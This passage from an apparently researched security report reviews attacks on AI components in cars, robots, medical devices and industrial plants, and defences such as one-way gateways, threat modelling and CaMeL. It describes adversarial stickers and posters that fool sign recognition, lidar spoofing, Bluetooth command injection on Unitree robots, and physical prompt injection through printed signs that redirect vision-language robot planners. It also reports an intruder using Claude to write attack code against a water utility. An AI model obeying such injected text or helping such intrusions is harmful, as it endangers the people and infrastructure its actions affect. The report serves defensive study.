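Other tests have also found that an attack can fool a model without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a patch on a single pedestrian led a simulated car's driving model to report extra stop signs, but the car never stopped for one.

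Some newer cars replace most of the chain with one large network, which leaves fewer separate stages to absorb an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches against such planners. On one driving log, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent a car off the road or the wrong way. As in the CARLA tests, the attacks affected the car's progress along its lane more than its direction.

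### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators and open-source software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling US brands and agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which car.

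The attacks were stickers meant to hide a sign from a camera, a physical form of the adversarial examples described earlier. The team reproduced three published methods and used each against two public sign-detection models, hoping the stickers would also fool the cars' unknown models. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one could read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign type. With six stickers for each pair, there were 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign.

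The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving a stop sign and the same car, they worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not seen. The reported rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and the two successes came from methods with reported rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

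One likely reason is that some cars remember signs. The team showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise it. If the approach contains m such moments, and the attack works at each with probability p, then

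chance of hiding a real sign = p^m

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets a false one displayed 97% of the time. These formulas treat the moments as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19, so the real gap is likely smaller.

Memory cannot fully explain why cars resisted the stickers, because the one car without it resisted all six and the car that failed had it. Carmakers may have trained their models on more varied images, or the stickers may have matched the public models too closely.

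The formulas suggest that attackers would do better with false signs. In support of this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of posters 60 centimetres square, designed with an image generator to look like street art or a logo. The team drove two commercial cars past posters meant to imitate a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign, and cleared each car's memory between runs. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real sign in the team's images, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

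Neither study measured whether a commercial car braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, using a poster that imitated a stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs, but never stopped for older attacks. A car recognised the new poster from about 30 metres away, but recognised one of the older designs only from about 15 metres, which left too little time to influence the car's decisions.

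The 28 failures give some support to the view that laboratory attacks exaggerate the danger. Most published stickers would not have hidden a sign from these cars, and a driver could still have seen it. But the two that worked did so every time on a recent car from a leading brand, even though they weren't designed for that car. The posters then succeeded against commercial systems almost every time. Remembering signs is useful to drivers and makes it harder to hide a sign, but it also makes it easier to fake one. Published success rates would have led a carmaker to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, so the maker has to test the finished car for both false and hidden signs.

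### Lasers and mirrors against lidar

Lidar attacks exploit a weakness that AI systems inherit from the sensor, which measures any light that reaches it at the right wavelength and time. The weakness exists whether or not a learned model uses the measurements.

In another NDSS 2025 study, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and fires laser pulses at it from up to 110 metres away. A car with a lidar on its roof drove at 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The device hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Braking from that speed takes 20 metres, not counting reaction time.

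This test covered only the sensor and the detector. The team then attacked a small vehicle fully controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but hit it at 5 km/h under attack. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. Autoware was using a detector that groups nearby points by fixed rules, so the collision did not depend on a trained model.

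Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method used to create the false wall. Some also give their pulses a simple "fingerprint" to distinguish them from other lidars' light. Fingerprinting limited an earlier attack to removing about 20% of the points, but the team's improved version removed at least 96% in stationary tests. Its effect on a moving car is less clear. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres, about as often as the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

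The attack requires expensive equipment and affects only lidar, so a camera might still detect the pedestrian. It also leaves an unusual pattern of random points that software could recognise and respond to by slowing the vehicle. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used a cheaper method, in which ordinary mirrors added objects to a lidar scan or removed them, and triggered hazardous driving in Autoware.

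An attacker can also use lasers to falsify a car's estimate of its own position. In road tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the position estimated by each of three common lidar-based methods by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. An error of 0.29 metres may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, according to an estimate cited in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026).

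### Wireless flaws in commercial robots

Security assessments of walking robots have found mistakes similar to those in the software advisories described earlier. To connect a Unitree G1 to Wi-Fi, the owner's phone sends the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the robot inserts this text into a system command without checking it. Someone within Bluetooth range can therefore send a "password" that contains a command, and the robot runs it with full administrator rights. Unitree encrypts the messages but uses the same key in every robot, so a key taken from one works on the rest. The flaw also affects Unitree's H1 and R1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2.

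*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) also reports a hard-coded key in the Go2's Bluetooth set-up. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) warns that a compromised robot might infect others nearby without human help. The survey compares six four-legged platforms and finds large differences in their security, with Boston Dynamics' Spot widely regarded as the benchmark. All of these flaws are inherited, because a remote-controlled robot would have them too.

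Every 300 seconds, the G1 also sent outside servers about 4.5 kilobytes of data on its battery, joints, orientation and running programs, without notifying the owner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but their evidence is weaker for sound and pictures. They saw microphone and camera data moving inside the robot and its local network, but say they could not confirm that it left that network. The quadruped survey nevertheless describes the sending of audio to outside servers as reported behaviour. The main connection carried about one megabit per second, thousands of times more than the regular reports require, and this difference needs an explanation.

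The team's verdict is also hard to reconcile with its findings. The longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), rates the G1's security "B+", and the shorter paper credits the robot with having no hard-coded secrets, despite the shared keys. The grade may be fair for the design as a whole, parts of which resisted the team's analysis, but it matters little to an owner when any stranger within Bluetooth range can control the robot. The paper recommends AI security tools as a defence, and the lead author's company, Alias Robotics, develops such tools.

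An intruder can also use a compromised robot to attack other computers. The team's hacking agent used the G1's access to Unitree's network to map the company's servers, and prepared logins that the team did not use. A factory that connects such a robot to its own network would give an intruder similar access to that network.

### Printed text that misdirects robots

Some robots use a model that takes in both images and language to decide what to do. Such a robot may follow instructions written on a sign, which is prompt injection through a camera. This adds a weakness that older vision systems lack, because they do not interpret written instructions.

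*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) found that a sign's ability to mislead an AI driving system can depend on its colours as well as its wording. A system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with the word "Proceed", but drove on when the team changed the sign's colours and kept the word. The team's method searches for wording, colours, size and position that work across many views of a scene. The attacker must be able to query the model and know its standing instructions, but doesn't need access to its weights. The signs succeeded in up to 81.8% of attempts against the driving system in simulation, and in at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

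Simple notes are less effective, and their effect varies more from model to model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) ran 5,670 trials with 20 kinds of note in a robot's workspace. The notes changed the plan in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may be out of date.

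The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. When GPT-4o mentioned the note, it obeyed 76.7% of the time, compared with 56.4% for Gemini and 20.7% for Qwen. The models almost never obeyed a note without mentioning it, which implies that Gemini mentioned the note in about half of all trials and GPT-4o in about a third. GPT-4o and Gemini would look almost equally safe in a test that counts only successful attacks, but they may need different fixes because GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often and was more likely to obey them when it did.

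*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) leaves out the camera and adds the hostile text directly to the robot's list of observations. It treats its success rates as upper limits because a real robot would sometimes misread a sign. Text can also cause harm without giving an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes how a printed label can make a household robot mistake one object for another.

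Three simple defences cut the success of the notes by 75–100%. One of them masks text in the camera image, which would hamper a robot that has to read labels and could also hide warnings meant to protect people. In a test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user told a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box. GPT-4o, which controlled the arm, ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The study's own filter handled both cases correctly, but it has to judge what each text means, and an attacker can try to mislead it too. A separate controller can limit the robot's force and speed without interpreting any text.

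### Medical devices

For medical devices, the available figures concern faults more than attacks. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale. Manufacturers recalled 40 of them (5.8%), some more than once, making 113 recalls in all. Software problems caused 85 of the recalls. These problems included wrong doses of medicine, delays in managing patients, and scans that the system lost or sent to multiple patients.

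An intruder who could change the software might cause the same failures on purpose, but the recall figures do not show how likely that is. They are also weak evidence of any weaknesses that AI adds, because they include AI-enabled devices whose faults had nothing to do with the AI. For example, one recall was for low battery life, and two devices had problems with a locking mechanism.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices. Reports of wrong or unexpected output involved 10 of them, about as many as reports of trouble operating the software (11) or using it as the manufacturer intended (12). Such counts could easily miss attacks on a model. If someone altered a scan so that the model overlooked a tumour, the hospital would probably record an ordinary wrong diagnosis and have no reason to look for an attacker. According to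 *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, the FDA recommends that manufacturers plan for deliberate manipulation of inputs and training data. A hospital would also need the original scan, stored where the intruder could not change it, to recognise an attack afterwards.

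## AI components in industrial plants and public utilities

A water utility's sensors and computers are spread over pumping stations, treatment works and offices that may be many kilometres apart. Engineers have traditionally protected the network that connects them by keeping it separate from the internet and from the company's office computers. AI components make this separation harder to maintain because they need data from the plant, and the computer that analyses the data is often elsewhere.

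### The levels of an industrial network

Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, starting with the physical process. At a water utility, the pressure sensors and pumps are at level 0. At level 1, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small and rugged computer, reads a sensor and switches a pump on or off. At level 2, operators supervise the process through control software known as SCADA and its screens. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Office systems for email, billing and planning are at levels 4 and 5. Between levels 3 and 4 there is often a "demilitarised zone", a small network where the plant and the office can exchange data without connecting directly.

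In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document lists established and possible uses of AI at each level.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies readings for training models and spotting deviations |
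| 1 | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA software, operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide management | Models that predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and tools that analyse plant and office data together |

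Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, while language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. A wrong answer matters more at the lower levels. A planner who receives a false maintenance forecast at level 3 has days to question it, but a controller at level 1 may act on a false reading before anyone sees it. Even a harmless office use can weaken security at the lower levels if the model needs a connection to equipment such as pumps.

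### How an AI model can open a path into the plant

Suppose a water utility buys a service that predicts pump failures, and the vendor runs the model in the cloud. The model needs live vibration readings, several years of history and the repair records. The easiest arrangement is to give the vendor an account on the historian that its servers can log in to at any time. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's inference server, perhaps through an unpatched pickle flaw, can use the account to enter level 3. The utility's firewall won't stop this, because it is set to let the vendor in. The vendor probably has similar accounts at its other customers.

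CISA and ASD's ACSC say that certain industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. Attacks on American water systems in July 2026 showed the danger of untracked connections. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) said the attackers were also targeting cellular modems installed by operators, vendors or the contractors who assemble such systems. These modems may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans. An AI product that comes with its own modem would create the same exposure.

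Attackers also look for software that connects plant networks to office networks. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, found a server running vNode, a gateway that passes data between industrial and office systems. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder tried a long list of default and guessed passwords on its login page, but none worked. Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks, found no evidence that the intruder got into the plant. vNode is not an AI product. However, an AI service that uses live plant data in the office needs a similar link, and that link adds to the plant's attack surface.

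Many older controllers lack encryption and passwords, which makes an intrusion more serious. The original version of Modbus, a common industrial protocol, sends commands unencrypted and has no way to check who sent them. An intruder on such a network can alter readings on their way to the AI model, or bypass the model and send commands directly to a pump.

Newer controllers can be just as open if nobody has configured their protection. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were using snap7, an open-source library, to read and write the memory of Siemens controllers, with programs disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies advise operators to watch for connections from computers other than engineering workstations, unusual patterns of reading, and timing that suggests a script. A legitimate AI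 product that collects readings could match all three descriptions. The operator therefore has to record which computer the product runs on and which data it reads. Otherwise, the alarms will either sound constantly or miss an intruder who imitates the product.

Timing also limits where a model can run. A controller repeats its program in a fixed cycle. If each cycle takes 20 milliseconds, the controller completes 25 cycles during a half-second wait for an answer from the cloud. A model that takes part in fast control therefore usually has to run inside the plant. Collecting data for a model can also congest the network that carries control commands.

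### Sending data out without a way back in

The agencies' main recommendation for AI connections is to push data out of the plant. A program on the plant's side sends readings to an outside server, where the vendor's service collects them, so the vendor needs no permanent account inside the plant. For data going to the business network, the agencies prefer one-way transfer through a staging area that the utility can audit.

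An ordinary network connection to an outside server carries data in both directions, even if the plant starts it, because the server has to confirm what arrives. An attacker who controls the server can send a malformed reply and may be able to take over the plant's sending program if it has a flaw. A unidirectional gateway physically removes the return path. It typically has only a light source on the plant's side and only a light detector on the outside, joined by an optical fibre. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend such gateways for connections to historians "where appropriate".

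One-way links out of the plant have drawbacks. The plant's systems cannot confirm that a reading arrived, so they have to send readings more than once or accept gaps. The vendor cannot log in to repair a fault. The model's predictions can't return over the link either, so someone has to read them in the office and order the work. This suits maintenance forecasts with days to spare, and it puts a person between the model and the pump. A model that adjusts the pump's speed every second has to run inside the plant, which then needs a way to bring in each new version and check its signature.

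A one-way link also does not protect data after it has left. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central collection of operational data can help an attacker plan more precise physical damage. Pressure and flow readings may otherwise be short-lived, but a model trained on them can retain traces for years. The agencies advise utilities to agree in the contract where their data goes and whether the vendor may train on it.

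The emphasis on outside access fits the available figures. In a survey by SANS (2025), a company that trains security staff, unauthorised external access accounted for half of all incidents in industrial systems. The figure covers every kind of outside connection, so it does not measure the risk from AI services alone.

### Keeping the plant running when the AI is off

The agencies want customers to demand control over when a product's AI features are on. They also suggest that customers ask whether the product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and that they require a bill of materials. The agencies want vendors to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such disclosure is useful because the CVE catalogue is poorly suited to recording cases where a model misbehaves on fully patched software.

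An off switch for an AI component helps only if something else can take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for a mechanism that returns every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that the operator sets beforehand. At the water utility, a model might vary the speed of a pump to save electricity, while an ordinary control program keeps the pressure between two limits. If the pressure goes outside those limits, or the model's output arrives late, the controller ignores the model and uses the ordinary program. The utility has to keep that program installed, up to date and tested, even if it runs for only a few hours a year.

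The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. If a model only gives advice, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If a model updates the control logic itself, the agencies suggest bringing in a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, another sensor gives a different reading, or the system changes state. These triggers are more practical than requiring a person to confirm every action, since nobody can approve one every 20 milliseconds. But they still come too late for some failures, and the agencies caution that problems can escalate before operators notice.

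Testing should start with simple simulations, which engineers can change quickly. It should then move to more realistic equipment, including setups in which real controllers run a simulated process, and only after that to the live plant. On a test installation, engineers can also cut the model's connection or feed it false readings to check whether the old program takes over, which few utilities would try for the first time while supplying water to customers.

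The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They cite reliability, since a model can produce a plausible but false answer. Prompt injection is another reason. If a model made these decisions, an instruction hidden in a fault report could cause it to shut down a pump or keep the pump running.

The advice is less clear about other learned models. The agencies list "maintaining a known safe state" as a task for small models on level 1 controllers, which sounds like a safety decision. Yet they warn that AI systems may not meet the standards for safety certification. A cautious designer could let such a model start a shutdown early, but never delay or cancel one that the conventional safety system has triggered.

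All of these measures are voluntary. Contributors to the document include BP and several companies that sell industrial security products, such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks. Most of the measures are sound practice for any new connection to a plant, though the agencies do not quantify how much each one reduces risk. They also acknowledge that the international technical standards for AI mainly address office IT.

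### Deciding whether AI is worth the added risk

Before taking any of these measures, an operator should ask whether an established tool would do the job. The agencies illustrate the decision with an invented organisation that wants to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Its conditions are that it must protect the collected data and log all access to it, that data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth, and that false alarms must be rare enough to avoid tiring the operators.

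The only risk mentioned in the example is replacing equipment too early. For a power station, missing a real failure could be worse, especially if staff inspect equipment less often because they rely on the forecast. The new connection to the plant adds another risk, and a rough calculation shows how much it can matter.

Suppose the generator is down for 100 hours a year at a cost of $10,000 an hour, and maintenance costs $400,000 a year. Meeting the targets would save $250,000 on downtime and $60,000 on maintenance, or $310,000 a year. If the connection adds a 1% yearly chance of an intrusion that costs $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which leaves $110,000 to pay for the AI system. At 2%, the expected loss is $400,000, which exceeds the savings by $90,000 even before the cost of the AI system is included.

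Nobody can estimate that probability to within a percentage point, so the calculation is inconclusive. It does show why the choice of connection belongs in the business case, since a one-way gateway might turn a bad investment into a good one. A simple alarm that sounds when vibration exceeds a fixed limit might also achieve part of the saving with no outside connection.

### Attacks on industrial networks in 2025 and 2026

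The attacks on American water systems were simple. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes intruders who reached Rockwell controllers over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Between 27 and 30 July, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. Some had flooding, and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA also reported boil-water notices, and neither its account nor the FBI and EPA's involves AI.

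CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The most common route was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that groups linked to Iran are suspected. In April, EPA (2026) had warned of Iranian-affiliated attacks on water systems.

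In December 2025, a group targeted combined heat and power plants and renewable energy management systems in Poland, according to findings by Dragos that CIO Influence summarises.

Incidents also appear to be increasing. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that 34% of the 696 industrial security professionals in SANS's 2026 survey confirmed an incident in the past year, up from 22% a year earlier. Of the reported incidents, 13% affected safety, nearly double the previous share. *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports that ransomware attacks on industrial companies rose by 11% in the third quarter of 2026. SANS's respondents chose to take part, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey, so 34% is probably a poor estimate for industry as a whole. The increase from the previous year is more informative, provided that similar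 people answered in both years.

Some attackers now use AI. The Monterrey intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and kept improving it during the intrusion. It also identified the vNode gateway as a possible route to the plant, although the intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment before then. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques. The main change was speed, as work that would have taken days or weeks took hours.

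The campaign against Siemens controllers also relied on AI-generated scripts. The US agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and testing tools for later disruption. The agencies' list of targeted models includes safety controllers, the type of equipment the TRITON attackers took over in 2017.

Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models achieved every objective in eight attack scenarios, and in one they got from a compromised outer system to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Dragos had written earlier in the year that it had not observed autonomous AI disrupting industrial systems in real attacks. This is compatible with the laboratory results, which show what the models can do rather than what attackers have done.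 An attack that fast would leave very little time for plants that rely on staff to notice an intruder in the office network before he reaches the controllers.

None of these accounts describes an attack on an AI component, such as poisoning, deceiving or taking over a model to disrupt a plant.

Low adoption may be part of the reason. In a survey by BlastWave, which sells industrial security products, 16.2% of respondents were testing AI agents for industrial cybersecurity, and only 5.0% had them in production. These figures leave out AI that helps run the physical process. Predictive models are probably more common than agents, since operators have used machine learning in engineering for many years. Attackers also had easier options than deceiving a model, such as changing a controller's password over the internet.

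As with medical devices, such an attack could look like an ordinary fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI, an operator or an intruder changed a setting.

### Manual skills and alarm fatigue

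Manual operation limited the damage in July 2026. The FBI and EPA list the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each utility was affected, and they advise operators to practise it. Many sites may be unprepared. In the SANS survey, only 15% of respondents said their site could run manually for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. In a separate survey that Hinton mentions, every security executive who answered expected production to continue after an attack.

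These figures describe industrial sites in general, but AI could make the problem worse. Operators who watch a model adjust the pumps get less practice at learning how the pumps respond. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may lose manual skills and may miss safety information that the AI has missed, though they offer no measurements of this effect. They also list operator training as a benefit of human oversight. Whether operators keep their skills depends on what they do during that oversight. Judging a pump's condition before looking at the model's answer maintains the skill, but clicking "approve" on a list of recommendations probably doesn't.

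False alarms further weaken oversight. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps and motors each day, and two of them are developing a fault. The model detects both but wrongly flags 2% of the other 998, so the operators receive about 22 alarms a day, of which 20 are false. After a few weeks, they will probably check each alarm less carefully. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm a day beside the two real ones, but a stricter setting usually misses more real faults. An attacker who can alter sensor readings can also trigger false alarms until the staff mute the system.

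An operator who sees only the model's input data is poorly placed to catch its errors. If an intruder has falsified the pressure reading, the model's recommendation will be wrong but consistent with the false reading on the operator's screen. The agencies recommend training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or the sound of the machine. A utility can also schedule shifts with the AI switched off, which gives operators practice and shows whether the fallback works.

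Four operators on a night shift, however skilled, cannot run all 60 of a utility's remote pumping stations by hand if the AI components fail. Conventional automation therefore has to take over first at most of them, so that the staff can go to the few stations where it has also failed.

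## Limiting the damage a compromised AI component can do

Handing control back to conventional automation works only if a person or a device notices that the AI component has gone wrong. A hijacked model may produce plausible numbers for weeks. Prompt injection, backdoors and flipped bits can all be hard to prevent or detect, so a designer can't count on keeping every attacker out or catching those who get in. It is safer to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and to limit the harm that output can do.

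The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government agencies, similarly advises organisations to expect that AI agents "may behave unexpectedly", and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The methods for containing a component and reversing its actions are much older than language models.

### Four principles from 1975

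*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. Teachers still use the list, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints the original page for a university course. Four of the principles apply directly to AI components.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. A model that forecasts pump failures has to read the plant's database of past readings, but it doesn't have to write to it or send commands to a pump. If an attacker takes over the model, withholding those permissions limits the damage. Least privilege also shortens the investigation, because only a program with a given permission can have misused it.

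Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this because designers make mistakes. If designers leave something off a list of permitted actions, the system refuses a legitimate request and a user complains, but if they leave something off a list of forbidden actions, the system allows a dangerous request and nobody notices. SGLang's "safe" unpickler failed in the second way. In a machine, however, refusing a command is not always safe. A chlorine pump that stops whenever it rejects a command leaves the water undisinfected, so the designer also has to decide what the machine should do instead.

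Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. To save time, programs often check a permission once and store the result. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent can then use the old permissions to reach account functions that should require a fresh check for each request.

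Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of a system small and simple. Ordinary users don't try to get past a security check, so its flaws don't show up in normal use and someone has to find them by inspecting the code. An engineer can read a hundred-line program that checks commands to a pump, but cannot read a neural network in the same way. This is a good reason not to rely on a second AI model alone to check the first.

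In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) concluded that least privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for AI components, whose protection has to come largely from simple checks around a model that nobody can fully inspect.

### Threat modelling in five steps

The principles leave open where the checks should go. Threat modelling is a structured way to decide this for a particular system, preferably before building it. Suppose a model sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant. Its inputs are the flow, the cloudiness of the incoming water and the chlorine left in the treated water, and a controller converts the dose into a dosing pump speed.

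1. List the assets, which are the things worth protecting. Here they include safe drinking water, an uninterrupted supply, the passwords for the control network and the logs.
2. Draw the data flows. Readings go from the sensors to the model, a dose goes from the model to the controller, and a command goes from the controller to the pump. New versions of the model arrive from a vendor, and engineers log in to change settings.
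3. Mark the trust boundaries. One lies where the vendor's updates enter the plant. Another lies between the model and the controller, even though the utility owns both.
4. For each part, suppose that an attacker controls it completely, and write down the worst that could follow.
5. Assign a control to each of these outcomes, with a person responsible for it and a test to show that it works.

| Part under the attacker's control | Worst outcome | Control |
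|---|---|---|
| Model or inference server | The controller receives any dose the attacker likes | A separate limiter between the model and the pump |
| Vendor's update service | A malicious model replaces the real one | A signature check, and the same limiter |
| Flow meter | A normal dose setting delivers far too much chlorine | A second flow meter and an independent chlorine sensor |
| Limiter | The pump delivers as much as it physically can | A small pump, and no remote programming of the limiter |
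| Engineer's login | The attacker switches the limiter off | Approval from a second person, or a physical key |

The fourth step does not consider how the attacker got in. A newly discovered flaw in the inference server makes a takeover of the model more likely but doesn't change what the attacker can do from there, so most of the analysis remains valid. The table also shows that a compromised limiter could do the plant more harm than a compromised model, and the utility can use this to decide where to focus its effort.

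A team will still miss some threats. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting from published lists of attacks on AI systems, such as those from MITRE and OWASP. It also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for faults within parts and for dangerous interactions between them, such as a correctly working controller acting on a false flow reading.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

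In a software agent, the riskiest part is usually a language model that both reads outside text and has permission to act. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", divides these jobs between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how CaMeL works with a small example in which a user wants an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

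A "privileged" model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no outside data. It writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address from the messages and sends the text to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the messages to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter stores the value in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.

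Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel with an instruction to forward the company's passwords. The quarantined model may attempt to follow it, but has no tool that can forward anything. The privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened the channel, and the plan contains no step for forwarding passwords.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. For example, a message might give the attacker's address as Bob's new one. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool use, a policy written in ordinary Python checks the tags and allows or blocks the action. One policy might block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

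That policy would stop the message to the attacker, but it would also stop a message to the real Bob, because his address comes from the same channel. The tags record where an address came from but not whether it is correct. The designer has to block such tasks, ask the user to confirm the address, or accept the risk.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software, where testers can hide attacks in the data the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of tasks completed with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the paper's own system completed 59. *SecureClaw* adapted CaMeL's code to its own set-up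 to compare it with a competing design, which may account for part of the gap between the two CaMeL figures.

The choice of model also has a large effect on how many tasks an agent completes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), agents with no such defence completed between 23% and 89% of AgentDojo's tasks, depending on the model. A completion rate for CaMeL therefore means little without the rate for the same model without the defence.

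Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) made a more direct comparison in *The LLMbda Calculus* by running CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policy checks on and off. Each model tried each of the 16 tasks three times.

| Model | Completed with checks off | Completed with checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Of the completed attack runs, 5 of 622 succeeded with the policy checks off and none of 588 with them on. Separating the plan from the data therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. The policy checks stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never use.

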